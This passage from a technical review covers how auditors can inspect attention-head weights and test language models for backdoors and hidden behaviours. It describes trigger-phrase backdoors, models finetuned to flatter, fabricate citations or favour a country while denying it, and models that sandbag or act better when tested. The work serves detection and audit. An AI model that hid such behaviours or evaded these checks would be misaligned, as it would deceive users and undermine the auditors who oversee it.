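The method also certifies less as models get deeper or wider. These figures are for top-token stability at a radius of 0.001:

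| Model and layer | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 (one prompt) | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

The calculation took about 5 seconds per prompt for layer 0 of GPT-2 small and about 45 minutes for layer 1 of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the widening gap to keeping only 128 of the thousands of columns in the linear map. Keeping more columns would narrow the gap but take more computation.

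Another of their results casts doubt on the certificates themselves. No attack can succeed where a valid certificate holds, so the certified share should never exceed the share that survives attack. But for total attention on chosen tokens in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, they report certifying 95.4 per cent of cases at a radius of 0.001, while only 89.0 per cent survived attack. At a radius of 0.005, they certified 85.4 per cent and only 44.8 per cent survived. They explain that the attack found harmful perturbations in certified cases, which would make those certificates false. The top-token results for GPT-2 do not have this problem, but someone should resolve the discrepancy before an auditor relies on the method.

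Researchers have also applied formal verification to whole circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, but its experiments are on vision models.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

For a very small model, one can prove a statement about every input by running the model on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding the model could make the proof shorter. They trained transformers with one attention head and no MLPs to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They then proved a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

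The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This explanation lets a proof skip most inputs. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Shorter proofs group many small numbers together and use the worst case for the whole group.

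| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The third saves much less and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The models perform as before, but the proof has to assume the worst about everything it no longer checks. When a proof replaced the table of attention scores with a simpler one that depended mainly on the size of the attended number, the bound was better for models whose real table was closer to the simpler one, so the quality of the bound is a test of the explanation.

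Gross and colleagues worked out the explanation on one model and then applied the proofs to 151 training runs with different seeds. This is a rare case of an explanation based on weights carrying over between seeds, though an easy one, because each model had only one head and there was no need to find the right one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the approach to compare explanations of small networks without attention that combined pairs of permutations of five objects. Their own explanation led to a proof that was three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from either of two earlier explanations. A failed proof can reveal that an explanation is incomplete in ways that ordinary tests miss, but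 it may also mean that nobody has found a good enough proof.

Wu and colleagues also require that the program computing the bound never overstate the accuracy, whatever explanation it receives, so a wrong explanation can only weaken the bound. An auditor could therefore use a developer's explanation without trusting it, as long as they trust the program.

### What blocks larger models

Gross and colleagues identify small errors with no known pattern as the main obstacle. When they simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, each error was small. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, and the resulting bound was so many orders of magnitude larger than the real error that it guaranteed essentially nothing about accuracy.

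More layers make this worse. If a layer can magnify an error by at most $K$, then an error of $e$ in its input becomes at most $Ke$ in its output, plus any new error. Zhang and colleagues calculated values of $K$ of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 for the four layers of their toy model. Their product allows an initial error to grow by a factor of about 57,000. Real errors probably grow far less, but proving this requires knowing why they do not combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation.

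Someone also has to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features cover several layers at once. The resulting bounds are somewhat informative within a single MLP layer but uninformative for a full model. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model, which is smaller than GPT-2 small.

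An alternative to proving worst-case guarantees is to estimate average behavior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide MLPs with random weights, calculating from the weights instead of running sample inputs. If researchers could extend such methods to trained attention heads, an auditor could estimate a head's average behavior from its weights alone. This estimate would not be a certificate, because the head could still behave differently on rare inputs.

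### Recovering heads from queries

A different kind of proof works back from behaviour to the weights. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) considers a single attention layer that a tester can run but not inspect. The tester can send any sequence of real-valued vectors and sees one number, calculated from the layer's output at the last position.

The tester sends one altered vector followed by $m$ copies of an ordinary vector $q$. Suppose first that there is only one head. Let $r$ be the exponential of the extra attention score that the altered vector gets compared with $q$, and let $c$ be the extra output it would produce if it received all the attention. Its share of attention is $r/(m+r)$. After subtracting the output for $q$ alone, the tester is left with

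$$R(m) = \frac{c\,r}{m+r}.$$

If $R(1) = 2$ and $R(2) = 1.5$, then $2(1+r) = 1.5(2+r)$, which gives $r = 2$ and $c = 3$. From two queries, the tester has learned how strongly the head responds to the change and what it copies. With $H$ heads, $R(m)$ is a sum of $H$ such fractions, and $2H$ values of $m$ are enough to separate them. The tester repeats this in other directions and uses sums of those directions to work out which results belong to the same head.

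If the tester chooses the directions at random, the method recovers every head with probability one, using $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries. For a layer the size of GPT-2 small's, that is about 28 million queries of at most 25 vectors each. The tester learns each head's QK matrix and the head's effect on the observed number, but not the full OV matrix. The separate query and key weights also remain unknown, as the symmetries of a head imply. The method recovers heads with the same QK matrix as a single head, or misses them if their effects on the observed number cancel.

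The exact result assumes perfectly precise outputs and arithmetic. Small errors in the outputs can cause much larger errors in the recovered weights, especially when two heads are nearly alike, and no single limit on this amplification holds for all models. Under further conditions, Kim and Kim extend the method to a transformer with one attention layer and a simple MLP, but not to deeper models.

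Under these conditions, a tester can get from queries all the information the weights contain about how the heads affect the observed number. Someone testing a deployed language model has far less freedom, because they can usually send only tokens from its vocabulary, and they see each layer's output only after later layers have processed it.

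## Weight inspection and behavioural tests in audits

An auditor who can only send prompts to a deployed model learns far less than Kim and Kim's tester, so access to the weights should help. How much it helps depends on the question. Auditors mostly want to know whether a model behaves badly in ways its developer missed or did not disclose, whether it can do dangerous things, and whether it has changed since someone last checked it.

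### What a list of head roles could answer

If an auditor correctly labelled every attention head in a model that secretly favours one country's interests, the list would include previous-token heads, induction heads and name copiers. It would probably have looked much the same before the model acquired the bias. Role names describe small operations that most language models need, whereas a hidden bias concerns how the model uses them on particular subjects.

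Dangerous capabilities are just as hard to see in a list of head roles. A head that links pathogens to diseases shows that the model associates those words, as any model trained on medical text would, but not that it could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. If no head does, the auditor learns even less, because an MLP may make the link instead.

Head weights are more useful for finding undisclosed changes. If two weight files differ, the developer may have retrained the model or may only have rewritten its weights in an equivalent form. For the heads, the auditor can tell which by comparing the QK matrices (with RoPE, the score matrices at several distances) and the OV matrices, after folding in the gains and putting both versions in the same residual-stream coordinates. A score that changes under equivalent rewrites could raise a false alarm. If the matrices differ, the auditor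 still has to find out what the change does.

### Language models that look for roles

Language models can now do part of this analysis. In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks and asked what the networks did, how to repair them and how to write new ones. They called this weight-space programming. Most of their tests had one to four attempts and no controls, so Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, using more attempts and grading rules written in advance.

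In one of the experiments, Kundu tested whether Claude could identify head roles from the weights alone. Kundu trained three transformers to predict text one character at a time, on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Each had 24 heads, six in each of four layers. Kundu removed the embeddings and the unembedding, so the networks could no longer run on text, and asked Claude which heads copied repeated patterns and which attended to the previous token. Claude could compute anything it liked from the weight matrices but could not pass inputs through them. To make the answer key, Kundu ran the full models on repeated random characters and included every head that scored at least 0.3.

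| Training text | Measured induction heads | Claude's usual answer | Measured previous-token heads | Claude's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 | 0.3, 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Romanised Japanese | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| English | 3.3 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Claude included the measured induction head in all 15 runs, five per network. Its mean F1 score, which combines the share of named heads that were correct with the share of correct heads that it named, was 0.70 for induction heads and 0.78 for previous-token heads. Naming every head in the last layer would also have caught the induction head each time, but with an F1 of 0.29. In every run, each head Claude named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out, so its errors on induction heads came from naming too many.

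Without any hint in the prompt, Claude used much the same methods as human researchers. It formed QK and OV products, often with the gains folded in, looked for rotations in the first layer, and compared composition scores with random matrices. It also assumed, as a person might, that previous-token heads must be in the first layer, and so never found head 2.0, the strongest one in the Python model. The 15 runs cost about $21, so an auditor could afford to repeat them. But they cover only three small networks, and the five runs on one network are not independent evidence of how well the method would work on a new one.

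Claude did badly when Kundu asked what language each network had learned. It answered "English" all 15 times. It had measured a useful clue, the approximate number of distinct characters, but explained it away.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found similar guessing with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but gave the same answer for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found the four that stood for vehicles, but wrongly named the classes as if they were in the standard order. When Ahmed scrambled the values within each array of weights, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10. An auditor should therefore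 trust such a reader more on which outputs belong together than on what the network recognises, and most audit questions are of the second type.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests language models on 42 tasks that involve working with network weights. The ten reading tasks include naming the game a small network plays, locating induction heads in transformers without embeddings, and using the change in a model's weights to work out what it learned from finetuning. Other tasks ask the agent to repair a network, write one from scratch, compress one without data, or recognise that a requested edit cannot work. The benchmark rotates and reorders each network's weights before the agent sees them, without changing the network's function, so the agent can't rely on remembering that head 4.11 of some public model is a previous-token head.

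Scores run from 0 to 1. Reading scores mainly reflect accuracy. Edit scores also fall if the model gets worse at other things, so a 10-point drop on a separate benchmark cuts the score by a fifth.

| Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (10) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
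| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compressing (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

These scores are all lower bounds. An automatic check gives zero to any run that seems to break the rules, for example by running the network, until a person reviews it. Nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs, which included 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 13 of DeepSeek's 42. Each task used only one seed and one or two attempts per model, so small differences mean little. The reading score is an average over all ten tasks, so it does not show how well any model finds induction heads.

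The most discouraging row for auditors is the one on impossible edits, where the three Claude models did about as well as random guessing. The agent has to tell from the weights whether a model has a skill that a small edit could unblock, or never learned the skill, in which case no small edit will help. A skill might be blocked, for example, by a habit of looping before the model reaches an answer. An auditor faces much the same problem when a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, since the model may lack the capability or merely not show it.

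### Weight Oracles

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a secret phrase. Backdoors are the best reason to read weights, because the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone enters the trigger.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to look for such signs. They turn each row of a target network's weight matrices into a vector, tagged with the matrix it came from, which the language model reads like a word. The targets are transformers with one layer, two heads and about 2,000 parameters.

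They first taught the language model to work out a target's output from its weights. The model could learn single multiplications but not chain them. When ordinary code handled the steps in between, the model predicted the outputs of new targets with 99 per cent accuracy. They then trained an oracle to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons. The training targets had ten kinds of harmless abnormality and no backdoors. They tested the oracle by asking 13 questions about each of 100 new targets, half of them with backdoors, and combined the answers into a suspicion score.

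The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 by chance. On a standard backdoor that works through the attention heads, the oracle averaged 0.93 over five runs. On a mixture of four kinds, some designed to be harder to find, it reached 0.81, with individual kinds ranging from 0.74 to 0.89. The best handmade statistic, built from the value and output weights, beat the oracle on the standard kind within this mixture (0.93 against 0.89) but fell to 0.45 on another. The oracle did better on the other three kinds, though only narrowly on one, so an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect would prefer the oracle.

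The oracle's false alarms would be a problem in practice. At the threshold that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had backdoors, it would flag about 9 of those 10 and 198 of the 990 clean networks, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

Kabra and colleagues say the oracle detects statistical signs that accompany backdoors, not the mechanism itself. Detection was worse when the oracle started from the network that had learned to work out outputs (0.73 against 0.81), so learning to follow a computation did not help it spot a suspicious one. The networks it inspects are also tiny. A single head of GPT-2 small has nearly 100 times as many weights as one of them, and the researchers expect that feeding in every weight will become impractical beyond a few million.

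### Clearing a healthy network

An audit must find flaws and also recognise when a network lacks them, since most networks that auditors examine will presumably not have the flaw they are looking for. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested both tasks on networks with 433 to 4,801 parameters. These networks decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automatic planning or needs a physicist, according to four written rules. The researchers planted flaws through the training data and gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the rules and the weights.

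Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 that ignored a rule or had altered a threshold. It found only one of three hidden triggers, and it cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for a verdict. The researchers also compared each network's decisions with the rules on about 400,000 requests, which exposed every flaw. Simple behavioural probing found the ignored rules and altered thresholds faster than reading the weights did.

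This comparison puts weight reading at a disadvantage, because the rules could be written as a short program that gives the right answer to any request. Nobody can write such a program for a language model, so its behaviour can't be checked exhaustively in this way. The result on healthy networks applies more readily to language models. If Claude can't confirm that a network of a few hundred parameters follows four rules, a clean report on a large model's weights should provide little reassurance.

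### Reading the change a finetune makes

Auditing becomes easier when the auditor trusts an earlier version of the model and has to judge only what changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied a team that hires a supplier to finetune its model for writing web requests. The finetune may contain a backdoor that sends requests to the wrong address, for instance one ending in "invalid" instead of "test", whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase. Bulut made 1,520 finetunes of a 270-million-parameter model, Gemma 3 270M, and summarised each on one page without running any text through it:

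1. Subtract the trusted model's weights from the finetune's. For every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including each head's OV matrix, find the main directions of the difference and list the tokens that lie closest to them.
2. Take the 115 tokens that occur in the answers to six example tasks. Pass each token's embedding through the last MLP of both models, and list the five tokens whose scores the finetune raises most.
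3. Next to each result, note how many clean finetunes show the same thing.
4. Give the page to GPT-6 Astra, with the example tasks and a short brief describing what the finetune should do. Flag the finetune if the reader thinks it more likely than not that it does something else with security implications.

In a typical backdoored case, one row showed that the finetune raised five forms of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean finetunes did so.

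GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored finetunes, or 85 per cent, and described the change correctly in all 40. In three groups of 320 clean finetunes each, it wrongly flagged 7 ordinary ones, 2 that had seen the suspicious word in training without learning to substitute it, and 3 in which that word also went with a particular phrase. At 95 per cent confidence, the true false-alarm rates are below 4.07, 1.95 and 2.41 per cent respectively. The last two groups are a weaker control than they look, because the suspicious word appeared on only 2 of the 736 pages for finetunes of these kinds.

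Two further checks suggest that the language model used the evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the substitution, it flagged none of the 47, but when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the brief allowed the new address, the language model flagged only one. But a short script reading the same page also caught 40, with 26 false alarms among the 320 ordinary finetunes compared with the language model's 7. Their overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

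If 1 per cent of finetunes had this backdoor, about 28 per cent of flags would be correct, a far higher share than for the oracle. That might be accurate enough for choosing which finetunes to examine closely.

#### Twelve forward passes

Bulut also tried a test that needs only twelve forward passes. It runs the trusted model and the finetune on each of the six example tasks, with the correct answers included. A script then lists the tokens that the finetune makes at least twice as likely as the trusted model does, and the same language model judges the resulting page. In the table below, an adapter is a finetune that adds small matrices to the model instead of changing all its weights.

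| Finetunes | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers trained | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$), but the difference for adapters is too large for that. These adapters changed only attention weights, yet the reader still missed the change. This is partly because the more informative half of the page describes the last MLP, which the adapters did not change. Bulut points out that a different summary might do better.

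None of the twelve passes included the secret phrase. Training had made "invalid" slightly more likely after a host name even without the phrase, and comparing probabilities revealed this shift, which ordinary answers would not have shown. So testing can find a backdoor even if nobody guesses the trigger, contrary to the usual argument, at least when the auditor can see probabilities and has a trusted model for comparison.

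Neither method has been tested on a wide range of backdoors. The weight summary found 14 of 16 backdoors that redirected requests to a destination Bulut had not used when designing the summary, but only 2 of 16 harmful changes of kinds proposed by another language model. In a small repeat on a model with 1 billion parameters, all 9 backdoors were flagged, with no false alarms among 27 clean finetunes.

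#### The value of a matched model

In earlier experiments, Bulut gave a language model the weights of two finetunes, one clean and one backdoored, and it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

Kundu's replication includes a similar test with pairs of Gemma 3 270M finetunes. One model in each pair answers questions honestly, and the other agrees with whatever answer the user suggests. Claude identified the agreeable model from weights alone in all six runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra had failed in all four attempts in the original study. Claude computed how strongly each head's OV matrix copied answer labels such as "A" or "B", and chose the model whose late heads copied them more strongly.

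This is the closest that reading heads has come to answering a real audit question, but the case was unusually favourable. The agreeable models had learned to copy a label, which is the easiest thing to see in an OV matrix, and Claude knew that exactly one model in each pair was agreeable. There were only three pairs, so guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Claude also named the heads it thought responsible, and Kundu tested whether they attended much more to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model. None of the heads Claude named from weights alone passed, but all of them did when it could also look at attention patterns on prompts it wrote. The weights-only answers were claims about copying, which this test can't settle, and Kundu did not ablate the heads.

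### Behavioural testing in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of audit tools, *AuditBench*. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 given one extra tool at a time, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

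| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of those three methods without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
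| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools only send prompts and read the answers. Most of their advantage comes from a second model that writes many different prompts, since the same methods did no better than plain chat without it.

The five tools that look inside the model, including dictionary features and a language model trained to describe activations, gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the models had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points when they had the stronger kind. The tools sometimes helped much more. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, plain chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs and dictionary features in 8, because features about AI governance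 led the investigator to ask about that subject, though two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15.

AuditBench does not test static weight analysis, because all its internal tools used activations, but its results suggest how much a list of head roles would help an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that relevant evidence often failed to help. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, dictionary features pointed to competitive programming, yet the investigator kept asking generic questions. The label "induction head" is less related to any hidden behaviour than "competitive programming" was to this one, so it would probably help an investigator even less.

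Allowing ten guesses raises the success rates. Every model had something to find, so the rates do not measure how often an investigator would report a problem in a normal model. The behaviours also came from narrow finetuning, which may leave clearer traces than gradual development over a long training run.

### What each approach misses

Behavioural testing depends on trying the right input. If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ random tests include it at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, 100,000 tests miss it 90 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of including it takes about 3 million tests. No realistic number of random prompts would contain a secret phrase. Comparing the model's probabilities with those of a trusted model can help, as it did for Bulut, but nobody knows how many kinds of backdoor show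 up in this comparison.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing only a finished model is not enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Static analysis avoids this problem because the weights do not change during a test. Tools that read activations avoid it only in part, because someone still has to choose the prompts.

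The most successful weight-analysis method here needed a trusted earlier version of the model and dozens of clean finetunes made with the same recipe, neither of which an auditor of a newly trained model has. Bulut did not test what happens when the recipe differs. Auditors also have to recalibrate thresholds for each architecture, because the numbers that mark a previous-token head in GPT-2 are nearly the opposite of those in Llama. A certificate could replace a threshold for some narrow claims about a head, but not for a claim about a model's behaviour.

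Weights are also only part of the system people use. Companies often deploy a compressed copy with lower numerical precision, and an audit of the original covers the copy only if someone checks that the two behave alike. System prompts can matter even more. Some AuditBench models were trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and they showed their hidden behaviour when a prompt identified them as PRISM-4. An auditor who examined their weights without that prompt would have had little reason to look for the behaviour. Tools such as web search also expose the model to text written by strangers. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

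In most audits, behavioural testing should come first, and auditors should use weights to decide what to test. If a row in a weight summary looks suspicious, an auditor can write prompts around the word in that row. If the prompts show nothing, the row may have been noise or the prompts may have missed the trigger, so the auditor should report the suspicion as unresolved. Weights are much less useful as the final proof that a model is safe.

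### Whether auditors have the weights

Anyone can download Llama and analyse its heads, but outside assessors of the strongest closed models depend on what the developer allows. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

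Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The same could happen to an analysis of weights, since details of a model's architecture may help competitors.

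A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether evaluations can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

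OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the promise is still unmet. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo Research had said OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and adds that the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

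These terms do not show that assessors at either company can load a model's weights and compute with them. Access to internal tools might mean running models and reading training records while the weights stay on servers that few employees can reach. "Employee-like" access could also exclude the weights, because a company may keep them from most of its own staff. Apollo Research and Transluce describe work on behaviour, training and evaluations, much of which they could do without using the weights directly. Goodfire makes tools for looking inside models, including the dictionaries used in AuditBench, so it is probably the most likely of the four to need internal access.

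An assessor who wanted to study heads would have to ask for the weights of the deployed version and the version before it, details of the architecture and position scheme, enough computing power to analyse the weights, and permission to publish at least the method and the error rates. The weights could stay on the company's premises, where the assessor could run an agreed script and take away only the results.

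### Evidence for common audit questions

| Audit question | What head weights can add | Evidence an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed since the last audit? | A direct comparison of each head's QK and OV matrices | Both sets of weights, including the MLPs, and tests of both versions if they differ |
| Does a finetune do something outside its brief? | Tokens that the changed heads now write | A trusted earlier version, clean finetunes for comparison, and a comparison of output probabilities |
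| Does the model have a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | Suspicious words or directions to follow up | Detectors with known error rates on that architecture, then targeted tests; a negative result does not rule one out |
| Does the model flatter, deceive or favour someone? | Little, unless the behaviour comes down to copying | Many varied prompts, repeated runs and normal models as controls |
| Can the model carry out a dangerous task? | Almost nothing | Tests of the whole task, with tools and a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability |
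| Can this head copy, or attend to the previous token? | Most of the answer | Scores from the weights against a random baseline, checked by running the model |
| Does the model need this head? | A list of heads to test | Ablation on the relevant task, with other heads removed as a control |
| Is a given behaviour of this head impossible? | A bound or a proof | A certificate that states its inputs and assumptions |
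| Is the system people use as safe as the model the auditor examined? | Nothing about prompts, tools or monitoring | The deployed weights at their actual precision, and tests of the complete system |
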